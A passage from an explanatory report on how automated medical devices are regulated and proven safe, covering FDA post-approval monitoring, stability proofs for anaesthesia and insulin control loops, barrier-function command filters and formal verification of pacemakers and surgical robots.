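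Reports are better for discovering unexpected kinds of failure. In August 2025, Tandem Diabetes Care issued a correction for certain t:slim X2 pumps, the model that Brown and colleagues had tested. The FDA treats a correction as a form of recall. A fault related to the pump's speaker could trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery. By then, the company had confirmed 700 adverse events, including 59 reported injuries but no deaths. It planned a software update to detect the problem better and warn users with a persistent vibration.

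The dosing algorithm was not at fault, and 112 pumps used for six months could easily have shown no sign of the problem. The reports revealed it only after hundreds of users had experienced it. A registry of every device and every patient would at least provide N, and s could increase if pumps automatically reported each stoppage to the manufacturer. In September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring, the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use, including what should trigger a reassessment.

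### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring afterwards

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the discussion paper with the risk scale mentioned above. In it, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The FDA took comments until 19 October.

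Generative AI accepts open-ended inputs and can give different answers to the same one, which raises the question of what trials and use after approval can show about rare failures. Before approval, the FDA is considering an assessment loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation under clinical conditions. The second step could use shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists methods that could be used to monitor devices after approval. Manufacturers might repeat the standard tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of cases, and watch for a gradual decline in performance.

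For automatic treatment devices, the arithmetic of rare failures supports part of this proposal. No manufacturer can run a trial of 30,000 procedures for every new robot, so every approval already leaves uncertainty about failures that rare. Waiting also harms patients if the device is better than current care. With good monitoring, the FDA could approve a device for a limited number of hospitals, require a record of every procedure, and allow wider use as the upper limit on the failure rate falls.

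Monitoring is also useful for devices that keep changing. If a device is built on another company's AI model, that model may change after the device is approved, and a trial of the old version would then be of limited help. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect such changes and which ones need the agency's agreement in advance.

One argument against relying on monitoring after approval is that patients can be injured before it detects a problem. Suppose a device injures 1 patient in 1,000 and clinicians review a random 1% of cases. On average, about 100 patients would be injured before one of them appeared in the sample. Clinicians could not stop the errors in the meantime, because the device acts too fast for them to intervene. Shadow deployment is also less helpful for a surgical robot, because it can show what the robot would have done but not how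 the tissue would have responded.

Past experience gives some reason to doubt the monitoring itself. The reports on surgical robots lacked a denominator for 14 years, and a separate research project had to estimate one. Generative AI has no record at all, because in September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. The FDA has offered a similar exchange before, in guidance on how it weighs benefits and risks, but Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to follow through.

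Earlier approval in exchange for monitoring afterward looks most reasonable where an error is reversible and the device records it automatically. It is hard to justify for a robot that cuts quickly beside an artery, unless hard limits built into the machine keep the possible injury small from the first patient on. The FDA would also need the power to enforce the monitoring. Its paper leaves open whether existing law provides that power, and Lenz thinks the ideas for control after approval may require new authority. Until that is settled, a manufacturer could receive the earlier approval and then neglect the monitoring it promised.

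## Proofs that a control loop is stable and reaches its target

Unlike a trial, a mathematical proof can cover every starting point and every later moment of a treatment, but it applies only to the equations that model the patient and the machine. Most proofs about control loops concern stability, convergence or both.

### Exact definitions

Let x be the difference between the controlled quantity and its target, for example an anaesthesia monitor's reading minus the target reading of 50. The target is then x = 0.

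The target is stable if, for every limit ε > 0, there is a starting distance δ > 0 such that

|x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all later t

A control loop is stable if, for any limit on how far the reading may stray from its target, such as 10 points, there is a starting distance δ from which the reading never exceeds that limit. The definition doesn't say how large δ must be, so a loop that stays within 10 points only after disturbances smaller than 0.1 point could still count as stable.

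Convergence means that x(t) approaches 0 as t grows without limit. A frictionless pendulum is stable but doesn't converge, because a small push makes it swing slightly forever. A system with several interacting quantities can also converge without being stable, because even a tiny disturbance may carry it far from its target before dying out.

A target is asymptotically stable if it is stable and the system converges to it from every starting point that is close enough. If the system converges from every possible starting point, the target is globally asymptotically stable.

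### Lyapunov's method

In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. It generalises the observation that a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom.

The engineer chooses a function V(x) that, like the ball's energy, is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The engineer then calculates dV/dt from the loop's equations and shows that it is negative everywhere except at the target. V therefore falls along every possible path. Because the system can't reach a higher value of V, it stays close to the target if it starts close enough.

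Convergence follows by contradiction. V falls but cannot drop below zero, so it must level off. If it levelled off at a positive value, the system would remain in a region that excludes the target, where V falls at a rate of at least some c > 0. V would then be below zero after time V(0)/c, which is impossible. V must therefore level off at zero, and it is zero only at the target, so the system converges to the target.

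A simple dosing loop shows the method at work. Suppose the controller corrects in proportion to the distance from the target, with gain k, and the patient's sensitivity s(t) varies but never drops below s_min > 0:

dx/dt = −k × s(t) × x

Choose V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x × dx/dt = −2k × s(t) × x² ≤ −2k × s_min × V

V therefore shrinks at least as fast as an exponential with rate 2k × s_min, and taking the square root gives

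|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| × e^(−k × s_min × t)

The distance never exceeds its starting value, which proves stability with δ = ε, and it goes to zero from any starting point. If k × s_min is 0.5 per minute, a patient who starts 40 points from the target is at most 3.3 points away after 5 minutes. The engineer only needs to know a lower limit for the patient's sensitivity.

This proof assumes that each dose acts at once. If it acts after a delay τ, the patient now responds to a dose that the controller calculated earlier. With a = k × s, and s now constant, the calculation becomes

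dV/dt = −2a × x(t) × x(t − τ)

This is positive whenever x has changed sign during the delay. For example, if the patient was too lightly anaesthetised when the controller set the dose but is too deeply anaesthetised when it takes effect, the dose pushes the patient further from the target. The simple V then no longer proves that the loop is stable, but the loop may still be stable, and a different V might prove it.

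### How a delay can destabilise a loop

The loop with delay obeys

dx/dt = −a × x(t − τ)

where a is the controller's gain multiplied by the patient's sensitivity. Its behaviour depends only on the product aτ.

At the limit of stability, the loop can oscillate without growing or shrinking, as in x = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives −ω × sin(ωt) on the left and −a × cos(ωt − ωτ) on the right. The smallest positive aτ for which the two sides are equal at all times occurs when ω = a and ωτ = π/2, so the limit is aτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The loop is asymptotically stable when aτ is positive and below this value.

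A similar test shows when the patient can reach the target without overshoot. A steady decline, x = e^(−rt), solves the equation only if aτ = rτ × e^(−rτ). The right side can't exceed 1/e, or about 0.37, so if aτ is larger than that, no steady decline solves the equation and the patient overshoots.

Suppose a developer tunes the controller so that aτ is 0.3 in the average patient. For the table, we assume that the patient stays at the starting distance until the first dose begins to act.

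| Patient's sensitivity | aτ | Predicted course |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the average | 0.075 | No overshoot; 95% of the way to the target after about 37 delays |
| Average | 0.3 | No overshoot; 95% of the way after about 6.5 delays |
| Four times the average | 1.2 | Stable, but overshoots by 70% of the starting distance; each later swing is about a third smaller |
| Six times the average | 1.8 | Unstable; the swings eventually grow by about a fifth each time |

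Cutting the gain to a fifth of its value would give the most sensitive patient in the table an aτ of 0.36, so that patient would reach the target without overshoot. But the average patient would need about 47 delays to reach it instead of 6.5.

Oscillation of this kind appeared in an early trial of automatic anaesthesia, *Closed-loop Control of Anesthesia Using Bispectral Index*. The system gave propofol to ten patients during hip or knee surgery, based on an index of brain activity from 0 to 100. In three of them, the index swung around its target.

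One suggested cause was a gain that didn't suit the patient. The researchers had tuned the controller's constants for a different brain signal and then reused them. Another suggested cause was the time propofol takes to pass from the blood to the brain, where its effect peaks 1.6 to 4.5 minutes after a change in the blood level. When the index fell below the target, the system gradually lowered the blood level. The brain continued to take up propofol, and anaesthesia continued to deepen, until the blood level dropped below the level in the brain.

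The trial also recorded a large overshoot after a disturbance. While a surgeon manipulated a patient's hip, the index rose from 50 to 84 within 90 seconds and the patient began to move. The system more than doubled the propofol level in the blood, and the index dropped to 34.

### Stability margins and robust control

Designers cannot tune a controller for a patient they have not met, so they leave a stability margin. They measure it by examining how a small oscillation changes as it travels around the loop. If the oscillation returns at its original size and exactly in time to reinforce itself, it never dies out.

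The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength could increase before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees of a full cycle, at the frequency where the wave returns at its original size. The delay margin is that same lag in seconds. The average patient in the example has a gain margin of 1.57/0.3, or 5.2, so the loop would be stable for a patient four times as sensitive but not for one six times as sensitive. The phase margin is 73 degrees, which means the delay could grow by 4.2τ before the loop became unstable.

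Each margin describes one change at a time. A patient who is both more sensitive and slower to respond can make the loop unstable even if neither change would do so alone.

Robust control addresses this by requiring stability for a whole set of patients. Let L describe how the loop with a typical patient changes a wave of a given frequency, including both its size and its timing. Suppose the response of any real patient differs from the typical one by at most a fraction w at that frequency. If the loop is stable with the typical patient, it is stable with every patient in the set as long as

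|w × L| < |1 + L|

at every frequency. The right side is the distance from L to −1, the value at which a wave sustains itself, and the left side is the furthest that a patient in the set can move the loop. If L is −0.4 at some frequency, the distance is 0.6. Patients who respond up to twice as strongly (w = 1) move the loop by 0.4 at most and are safe. Patients who respond three times as strongly (w = 2) can move it by 0.8, past the critical value.

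The review *Advances in pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic modeling for anesthesia, 1987–2024* gives a version of this condition for a system that controls propofol and the painkiller remifentanil together. This version adds the possible errors in the patient's response to both drugs, because both affect the same brain signal.

The condition covers infinitely many patients, including those whose responses fall between the ones the designers measured. But it treats each patient's response as fixed, and blood loss or another drug can change that response during an operation.

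### Automatic anaesthesia in children

Van Heusden, Dumont and colleagues (2014) took this approach from patient models to the operating room in *Design and clinical evaluation of robust PID control of propofol anesthesia*. Their PID controller calculates the infusion rate from the current distance to the target (proportional), the distance accumulated over time (integral) and how fast that distance is changing (derivative). PID remains common in this field, and recent research increasingly uses it to control several drugs together, according to *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia*.

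The team started with recordings from 30 children whose anaesthetists had set the doses by hand. It discarded recordings that showed a strong reaction to surgery in the first eight minutes, and 14 of the rest were good enough to yield a patient model. It then tuned the controller for large margins across all 14 models and used it on 23 children.

Anaesthesia was stable, but the overshoot was larger than in the simulations, averaging 10 points with a maximum of 20. Van Heusden and colleagues suggested that the models depended on the conditions of the original recordings, in which no controller was adjusting the dose. They built 14 more models from the new data, recalculated the margins and retuned the controller to put children to sleep faster.

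| Controller and models | Gain margin, median (lowest) | Phase margin, median (lowest) | Delay margin, median (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller, 14 models | 8.3 (4.0) | 65° (52°) | 286 s (209 s) |
| First controller, 28 models | 4.6 (2.1) | 56° (38°) | 237 s (113 s) |
| Retuned controller, 28 models | 3.6 (1.9) | 49° (29°) | 174 s (87 s) |

The first two rows describe the same controller, but its lowest gain margin fell by almost half because the team added more patients to the calculation. A margin therefore depends on which patients are included as well as on the controller. If the 28 children were a random sample, the next child would have a 1 in 29 chance of a lower gain margin than any of them. The sample was not quite random, because the team left out children who reacted strongly to early stimulation.

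The team used the final controller on 71 children aged 6 to 17 during gut examinations. The monitor reading stayed within 10 points of the target for a median of 89% of the time, and the team saw no oscillation. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with oscillation in up to about 4% of similar patients.

Anaesthetists still gave extra propofol by hand during the procedure in 10 of the 71 cases, and staff had to help with a blocked airway or a pause in breathing in 10. Such breathing problems can occur even when the reading is on target, so they don't contradict the stability analysis. Van Heusden and colleagues concluded that the system needed to respond better to painful stimulation before anyone used it in more demanding operations.

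The margins slowed induction, and children who were less sensitive to propofol took up to six minutes to fall asleep. The youngest were often among the slowest. Van Heusden, Soltesz and colleagues later redesigned the system for ages 5 to 10 in *Optimizing robust PID control of propofol anesthesia for children* (2019).

The controller's designers first reduced the differences between patients by scaling the dose to 70 × (weight/70)^0.75 instead of body weight, which treats a 20 kg child as if the child weighed about 27 kg. A computer then searched for the PID constants that corrected disturbances best while keeping the sensitivity peak, the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency, at 1.8 or less. This limit guarantees a gain margin of at least 2.25 and a phase margin of at least 32 degrees.

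The limit applied to 19 of the team's 20 patient models. The team left out the other because a blocked infusion line had probably caused its two-minute delay. Leaving it out is reasonable when modeling the body, but lines can also block in ordinary use, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting delays.

In 16 new patients, the median time to fall asleep was 3.7 minutes, about 1.2 minutes less than in children of similar age in the earlier trial. The team accepted some overshoot in return, because these children, unlike those in the earlier trial, didn't have to keep breathing on their own.

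A more complicated controller would probably have added little. In *Robust PID control of propofol anaesthesia*, Gonzalez-Cava, Bagge Carlson and colleagues (2021) compared controllers on 47 patient models from children. For each model, they calculated the best PID controller and the best linear controller of any complexity, under the same limits on sensitivity, noise and overshoot. The two performed almost equally well. Uncertainty about the patient reduced performance much more than the restriction to PID did, as shown by the larger gap between a controller tuned for one patient and a controller that had to suit all 47.

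### Controllers that adapt to the patient

An adaptive controller tries to reduce that uncertainty by learning about the patient during treatment. Soltesz, Hahn and colleagues describe one in *Individualized PID Control of Depth of Anesthesia Based on Patient Model Identification*. It starts as a robust controller for the whole population. Once the patient has reached a steady depth of anesthesia, it estimates the patient's response from the data so far and retunes itself. In simulations with 44 patient models, it counteracted the effects of surgery much better after retuning than before.

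Adaptation needs a convergence proof of its own, because the controller now changes while it is controlling. Consider a quantity that drifts away from its target at an unknown constant rate θ:

dx/dt = θ × x + u

The controller keeps an estimate q of θ. It applies the correction u = −(q + k) × x, with k > 0, and raises q at the rate g × x², where g > 0 sets the speed of learning. Choose a V that includes the error in the estimate:

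V = x² + (q − θ)²/g

When the engineer differentiates V, the terms with the unknown θ cancel and leave dV/dt = −2k × x². V can't grow, so x and q stay within limits, and a further step shows that x goes to zero.

The estimate need not become correct, because V stops falling once x is zero, whatever q is by then. To learn the true value, the controller needs data that vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. A patient who stays at the target reveals little about how a larger dose would act, and deliberately disturbing the anaesthesia to find out would be hard to justify.

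The proof also assumes that θ is constant, that the correction takes effect immediately and that the equation has the right form. If the patient reacts to an incision while the controller is adapting, the controller may treat the reaction as low sensitivity and raise its gain. Designers can limit this by restricting the constants to a range in which every setting passes the robust stability test. The loop then remains stable if the constants change slowly enough.

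The evidence so far comes largely from simulation. *In-silico evaluation of three control methodologies with model adaptation* (2025) also compared the calculated doses with those that anaesthetists had given real patients, and found a considerable match. The match makes the doses plausible, but it can't show that the loop is stable, because the controller wasn't dosing those patients.

### A surgical tool pressing on tissue

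A surgical robot has a similar problem when its tool touches tissue, because the designer doesn't know how stiff the tissue is. A controller that is stable in free air can make the tool chatter against bone.

Passivity offers a proof that doesn't depend on the stiffness. A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received and stored. Suppose the controller makes a tool of mass m behave as if a spring of stiffness K and a damper of strength b connected it to its target position. With distance x, speed v and a force F from the tissue,

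m × dv/dt = −K × x − b × v + F

The energy of the tool and its imaginary spring is E = ½mv² + ½Kx², and it changes at the rate F × v − b × v², where F is the tissue force on the tool. If the tissue is passive, its stored energy grows at a rate of at most −F × v. The F × v terms cancel when the two rates are added, so the total energy changes at a rate of at most −b × v². This is Lyapunov's method with the total energy as V. Contact therefore cannot produce growing vibration, whether the tissue is soft liver or hard bone.

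The tool comes to rest where the spring balances the tissue, at x = F/K, which isn't necessarily the target. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a tissue force of 1 newton, it stops 2 mm short. A stiffer controller would bring the tool closer but press harder on the tissue, and the theorem doesn't limit the force.

Living tissue isn't always passive, because a beating heart and breathing muscles add energy. The computer can add energy too, because it holds each force constant until its next cycle while the tool keeps moving. For a controller that acts as a pure spring of stiffness K and updates every T seconds, the arm's physical damping must exceed K × T/2 to keep the arm passive. At 10,000 newtons per metre and 1 millisecond, that is 5 newton-seconds per metre. Updating every 4 milliseconds instead would require four times as much damping.

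### Camera-guided motion

Some robots steer by a camera image and move until a chosen point appears where it should. The controller needs to know how the camera's motion shifts that point. For sideways motion at speed v, the point's image position s changes at the rate

ds/dt = −(f/d) × v

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and d is the distance to the tissue. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, use the full version of this relation, called the image Jacobian, for a robot that holds the camera during keyhole surgery.

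A single camera doesn't measure d directly, so suppose the controller uses an estimate D. It commands the speed v = k × (D/f) × e, where e is the distance in the image between the point and its desired position. Then

de/dt = −k × (D/d) × e

With V = e², the proof is the same as for the simple dosing loop. The error goes to zero for any positive estimate D. An inaccurate estimate only makes the motion faster or slower than intended.

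That result no longer holds when the image arrives late. The loop then has the same form as the delay example, with aτ = k × τ × D/d, where D is the assumed distance to the tissue and d is the actual distance. With k = 2 per second, a delay τ of 0.15 seconds and D = 120 mm, aτ is 0.3 if the tissue really is 120 mm away. If the camera moves to 30 mm from the tissue and the estimate isn't updated, aτ rises to 1.2 and the view overshoots. At 20 mm, aτ is 1.8 and the camera's swings keep growing.

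For motion in all directions, the estimated Jacobian must be close enough to the true one that every commanded movement reduces the total image error. The proof also requires the software to keep tracking the right point, the point to remain in view and the arm to move as commanded. Wang and colleagues list reasons a real arm may not move as commanded, including joint friction, stretching cables and bending instruments. They trained a statistical model on data from experiments with a commercial surgical robot to predict the resulting errors. Their formal guarantee covers keeping the instrument within view, not convergence to a target.

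A camera that converges to a fixed point can still lag behind a moving one. If the tissue moves steadily at 5 mm per second and k is 2 per second, the camera trails it by 2.5 mm for as long as the movement lasts.

### What the FDA asks manufacturers to show

The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices refers to the response specifications in IEC 60601-1-10, which cover settling time, overshoot, steady-state error and the ability to follow a changing target. The controller should meet these specifications across the expected range of patients and disturbances, with its robustness and stability taken into account, but the guidance doesn't require a stability theorem.

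Manufacturers who submit a mathematical analysis should explain why the method fits the device. The FDA gives gain and phase margins as an example of a method for linear processes, in which doubling the input doubles the response. Propofol's effect isn't linear over its whole range, so a developer who calculates margins from a linear approximation has to say where that approximation holds. The FDA also asks how simplifying assumptions limit the analysis's ability to predict clinical performance, and how safety mechanisms and fallback modes would compensate if those assumptions fail.

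Some devices switch between controllers, for instance from one that starts anaesthesia to one that maintains it. The FDA recommends defining criteria for each switch and designing the device so that switching doesn't harm the treatment. A stability proof has to cover the switching as well as each controller, because alternating between two stable controllers can produce an unstable loop.

The guidance contains a related warning about controllers that follow a table of clinical rules. A clinical study may have used the table to adjust the infusion once an hour, while the device applies it more often. If the drug acts slowly, doses could then build up, as in the earlier insulin example.

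### What a stability theorem leaves open

A proof would correctly show that the loop is stable for a patient with an aτ of 1.2. Suppose this patient starts awake with a reading of 95 and the target is 50. An overshoot of 70% of the starting distance from the target would take the reading down to 18.5, far below the usual range of 40 to 60, and the pump could stop giving the drug but couldn't remove what it had already given.

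Convergence also does not guarantee that the loop will come close to its target within any particular time. With a delay of one minute, the least sensitive patient in the same table would need 37 minutes to do so, longer than many procedures last. A developer can prove a time limit, as in the simple dosing loop, but only by assuming a minimum sensitivity and showing that real patients meet it.

The theorem also takes the target as given. In the trial of the 71 children, anaesthetists raised the target above 50 in 21 cases and lowered it below 50 in 7, because the right depth depended on the child and the procedure. In the early trial with ten adults, the patient with the worst oscillation had a target of 57. The oscillation decreased markedly after the anaesthetist lowered the target to 45, and the researchers suspected that anaesthesia at 57 had been too light. A better controller might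 have held that patient steadily at 57, close to waking up.

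## Proofs that a device never enters a forbidden state

To rule out an overshoot like the drop to 18.5 in the anaesthesia example, a developer has to prove a claim other than convergence, for instance that the reading never falls below 40 during treatment.

Proving that a system converges to its target state does not prove that it avoids forbidden states on the way there. Avoiding forbidden states does not guarantee convergence either. For example, an anesthetic pump that never starts cannot give an overdose, but it also never puts the patient to sleep.

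### Stopping before a boundary

Suppose a tool moves towards a boundary at speed v, and the robot needs a delay τ before its brake begins to act. The tool travels vτ during the delay. If it then slows at a constant rate b, it stops after a time v/b, and its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2b). The tool stays on the permitted side only if the remaining distance d satisfies

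d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b)

At 20 mm/s with a braking deceleration of b = 500 mm/s², the braking distance is 0.4 mm. A delay of 10 milliseconds adds 0.2 mm, so the tool needs 0.6 mm to stop. A delay of 100 milliseconds adds 2 mm, which raises the total to 2.4 mm. Doubling b would reduce that total by only 0.2 mm.

The same condition gives the highest permitted speed at a given distance:

v_max = −bτ + √(b²τ² + 2bd)

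At 1 mm from the boundary, the tool may move at 27 mm/s if the delay is 10 milliseconds, but only at 9 mm/s if it is 100 milliseconds.

This derivation assumes the speed stays constant during the delay. If the motor instead keeps accelerating at 500 mm/s² for 100 milliseconds, the tool reaches 70 mm/s before the brake acts and needs 9.4 mm to stop. A proof therefore has to cover the worst thing the motor could do during the delay.

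### Barrier functions and command filters

A tool 0.1 mm from an artery and moving towards it at 20 mm/s has not harmed anyone yet, but a brake of this strength cannot stop it in time. The safe set, the states the device must stay within, therefore has to exclude this state. If we ignore the delay for now, the safe set contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/(2b).

A barrier function h is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it. For the tool, h = d − v²/(2b). To prove that the device can stay in the set, an engineer shows that in every state of the set, the device can carry out at least one command for which

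dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. If the controller always chooses such a command, h(t) is at least h(0) × e^(−αt). It may shrink towards zero, but it never becomes negative.

Full braking passes this test. The distance changes at the rate −v. If a is the tool's acceleration towards the boundary, then

dh/dt = −v − v × a/b

With a = −b, the right side is zero, which satisfies the inequality wherever h is non-negative.

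A barrier function restricts motion less than a Lyapunov function, which must decrease everywhere except at the target. The inequality permits almost any motion far from the edge of the safe set, where h is large, and becomes strict only near the edge.

Engineers use the inequality in a command filter, a program that sits between the main controller and the motors. In each cycle, the filter receives a proposed command u_p and finds the command u that minimises

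(u − u_p)²

among all commands that satisfy the barrier inequality and that the motors can carry out. If the proposed command already satisfies it, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose the tool is 3 mm from the boundary and approaches it at 20 mm/s, with α = 10 per second. Then h is 2.6 mm, and the inequality permits an acceleration of up to 150 mm/s². The filter leaves a proposed acceleration of 100 mm/s² unchanged and reduces a proposed 300 to 150. At 0.6 mm and the same speed, h is 0.2 mm, and the filter brakes at 450 mm/s² or more, whatever the controller proposes. If the motors can control each direction separately, the filter leaves sideways motion unchanged, because altering it would increase the difference from the proposed command without helping to satisfy the inequality. The filter works without information about how the controller computed its command, so developers also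 put filters around learned policies.

A single simple function often describes the permitted region badly, for example when a surgeon wants to work on both sides of a nerve. In *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, Jiang and Clark (2026) cover an irregular region with several simpler sets, each with its own barrier function, and let the filter switch between them. In one version, the filter switches when the current barrier function permits hardly any commands and another permits clearly more. The gap between these two thresholds keeps the filter from switching back and forth endlessly within an instant.

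Jiang and Clark check their barriers by searching for ways to write polynomials as sums of squares. For instance, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is never negative. A longer decomposition of the same kind can prove that every state in the region has a permitted command. The method covers infinitely many states at once, but it requires polynomial equations of motion.

### Computing every state the model can enter

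To use a barrier function, the engineer has to find a suitable h. Reachability analysis instead computes every state that the controller and patient model can enter.

Suppose a tool starts between 3.0 and 3.2 mm from a boundary and approaches it at a speed between 10 and 20 mm/s. After 10 milliseconds, its distance is between 2.8 and 3.1 mm, and after 20 milliseconds it is between 2.6 and 3.0 mm. Each step covers every combination of starting distance and speed, whereas a simulation would follow one combination at a time.

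For complicated equations, the computer usually can't find the exact set of reachable states, so it computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain them. If this larger set doesn't overlap the forbidden region, the model can never enter that region. If they do overlap, the model may be able to enter the region, or the overlap may contain only states the model can't reach.

Pacemakers suit this kind of analysis because their software mostly measures time. It waits for a natural heartbeat and delivers a pulse if none comes within a set interval. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues used specifications from the manufacturer Boston Scientific to model a pacemaker as timed automata, which are networks of states and clocks. They connected it to a simple heart model that could beat at any time within set limits. The software tool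 UPPAAL then examined all the possible timings by grouping them into a finite number of cases.

They proved two limits for the basic pacemaker. The time between successive events in the lower heart chambers, whether natural beats or pulses, never exceeds the programmed maximum, so the rate does not fall too low. The pacemaker also never delivers a pulse to these chambers too soon after the previous event, so it does not drive the heart too fast. Both limits apply to the signals that the device senses and delivers, so a pulse counts even if the wire has moved and the muscle doesn't contract.

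Choosing the heart model is difficult. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues explain in a follow-up study, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, that the model has to be detailed enough to express the medical requirements and general enough to cover every input the pacemaker could receive. A very general model covers more patients but can also beat in ways that no real heart does, so the analysis may report a danger that cannot occur.

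Insulin control involves continuous quantities as well as timing. In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) examined a simple controller that chooses one of five insulin rates every five minutes based on the glucose reading. They designed the controller to test verification methods, not for use in patients. Their patient model belongs to the same family as the UVA/Padova simulator.

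The analysis covered the 12 hours after an evening meal. The meal could contain 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, glucose could start at 120 to 160 milligrams per decilitre, and every sensor reading could be wrong by up to 10 in either direction. Whenever the range of possible readings included a threshold between two insulin rates, the computer followed each rate as a separate branch. The number of branches could grow rapidly over 144 control cycles, so the computer merged branches that had reached the same moment. Each analysis took about four to five minutes.

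| Property | First set of insulin rates | Second set, with higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never falls below 70 | Proved | Proved |
| Glucose never rises above 300 | Not proved, although simulations found no violation | Proved |
| Glucose is between 70 and 180 in the last two hours | Not met | Not met |

With the first set of rates, the computed glucose range extended above 300. The simulations did not confirm that glucose could rise that high, so this may have been a false alarm. The second set kept the patient out of both dangerous ranges but did not bring glucose back to normal by morning, so the controller was safe as defined but not a good treatment.

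The result holds for one published set of patient parameters. Chen and colleagues also replaced the equations for digestion with a simpler fitted curve and didn't prove a limit on the difference between them, so the theorem applies to the simplified model of the patient. They left out exercise, further meals and sensor errors above 10. Simulations of the 300 virtual patients cover far more variation between people, but only for the meals and sensor errors tested.

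### Doses that are safe for every patient model

An infusion can present the same problem as the tool 0.1 mm from the artery. The patient's blood pressure may still be acceptable when the drug already in the body is enough to push it below the limit, even if the pump stops at once.

Engineers exclude such states by computing the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one permitted course of treatment keeps the patient within the limits. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) does this for propofol, which lowers blood pressure as well as inducing anaesthesia. It uses models of the blood pressure response of ten at-risk patients. Pressure was not allowed to fall by more than 50% from its starting value, and the pump could deliver between 0 and 600 millilitres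 an hour.

An ordinary PID controller sets the dose while the patient's state is inside the kernel. When the state reaches the edge, a safety controller takes over and chooses a dose that keeps it inside. This arrangement is a command filter that uses a precomputed set instead of a formula for h.

The system doesn't know in advance which of the ten models describes the patient, so it keeps the state inside the overlap of all ten kernels. In general, this would not be enough, because each model might have a safe dose from the same state without any single dose being safe for all of them. Yousefi and colleagues prove that one common choice of dose works here, using the fact that the drug acts in the same direction in every model and its effect differs only in strength and timing.

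They then simulated nine of the patients, for whom they also had models of anaesthetic depth. With a safety system that used the patient's own model, all nine reached an adequate depth under the 50% limit, but some did not under limits of 30% or 40%. The system that protected against all the models at once kept every patient's blood pressure within the limit, but most patients were not anaesthetised deeply enough. One very sensitive patient in the set was enough to restrict the dose for everyone.

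To reduce this caution, the system discards a model during treatment if its predicted fall in blood pressure differs from the measured fall by more than 17 percentage points. The overlap of the remaining kernels can then grow. In clinical recordings, the first few minutes of data were enough to exclude the most unusual models. With this addition, all nine simulated patients reached an adequate depth.

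The guarantee holds only if the patient's true response is in the set, which Yousefi and colleagues concede may not be realistic. The 17-point figure is the largest error they found in the same ten patients. If these were a random sample, the next patient would have a 1 in 11 chance of a larger error, and the system could then discard the correct model. The limit is also generous, because a fall of 45% satisfies the theorem and many anaesthetists would treat a much smaller fall.

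### Proofs about software and motion together

The insulin analysis needed a number or a range for every quantity. A theorem can leave quantities unspecified and hold for any boundary position, for example. To prove such a theorem about a surgical robot, engineers need a logic that describes both the software, which decides in steps, and the tool, which moves continuously. They call this combination a hybrid system.

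Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, explain one such logic, differential dynamic logic. The engineer writes the robot as a short program for reasoning about, not for running. One line lets the surgeon apply any force at all. Another contains the software's decision. A third contains the equations of motion and lets time pass. The program then repeats these lines any number of times. The theorem has the form

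safe → [ctrl] safe

In words, if the tool starts in a safe place, it is in a safe place at every moment, however the program ctrl runs.

The proof resembles a proof by induction. The engineer looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true through every pass of the loop and implies safety. The paper's simplest example has one boundary at p = 0, where p is the tool's distance from it, and a slow zone of width D in front of it. The surgeon's force f is positive when it points away from the boundary, and the robot turns it into speed:

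dp/dt = g × f when p ≥ D or f ≥ 0

dp/dt = g × (p/D) × f when p ≤ D and f ≤ 0

The invariant is p ≥ 0. If the surgeon pushes away from the boundary, p grows. If the surgeon pushes towards the boundary from outside the slow zone, p stays at or above D until the tool enters the zone. Inside the zone, a constant push towards the boundary gives p(t) = p(0) × e^(−g|f|t/D), which never drops below zero. These cases cover everything the control program can do. Once the engineer enters the model, the theorem and the invariant, the theorem prover KeYmaera can complete the proof automatically.

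### The skull-base surgery robot

This example is a simplified version of a research robot from Johns Hopkins University, which holds a surgical tool together with the surgeon during operations at the base of the skull. Before the operation, the surgeon encloses the working area with flat virtual boundaries. The robot senses the force of the surgeon's hand and lets the tool move at a matching speed. It slows the tool near a boundary and should stop it there.

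In an early version, the robot slowed the tool in all directions near a boundary, which also made it hard to move away again. Its designers then changed the algorithm to reduce only the part of the velocity directed at the boundary. If n is a direction of length 1 that points from the boundary to the safe side, the new velocity is

v_new = v − (1 − d/D) × (v · n) × n

Here v · n is the component of the velocity along n. The robot removes none of its velocity toward the boundary when it is at the outer edge of the slow zone (d = D), and all of it when it reaches the boundary (d = 0).

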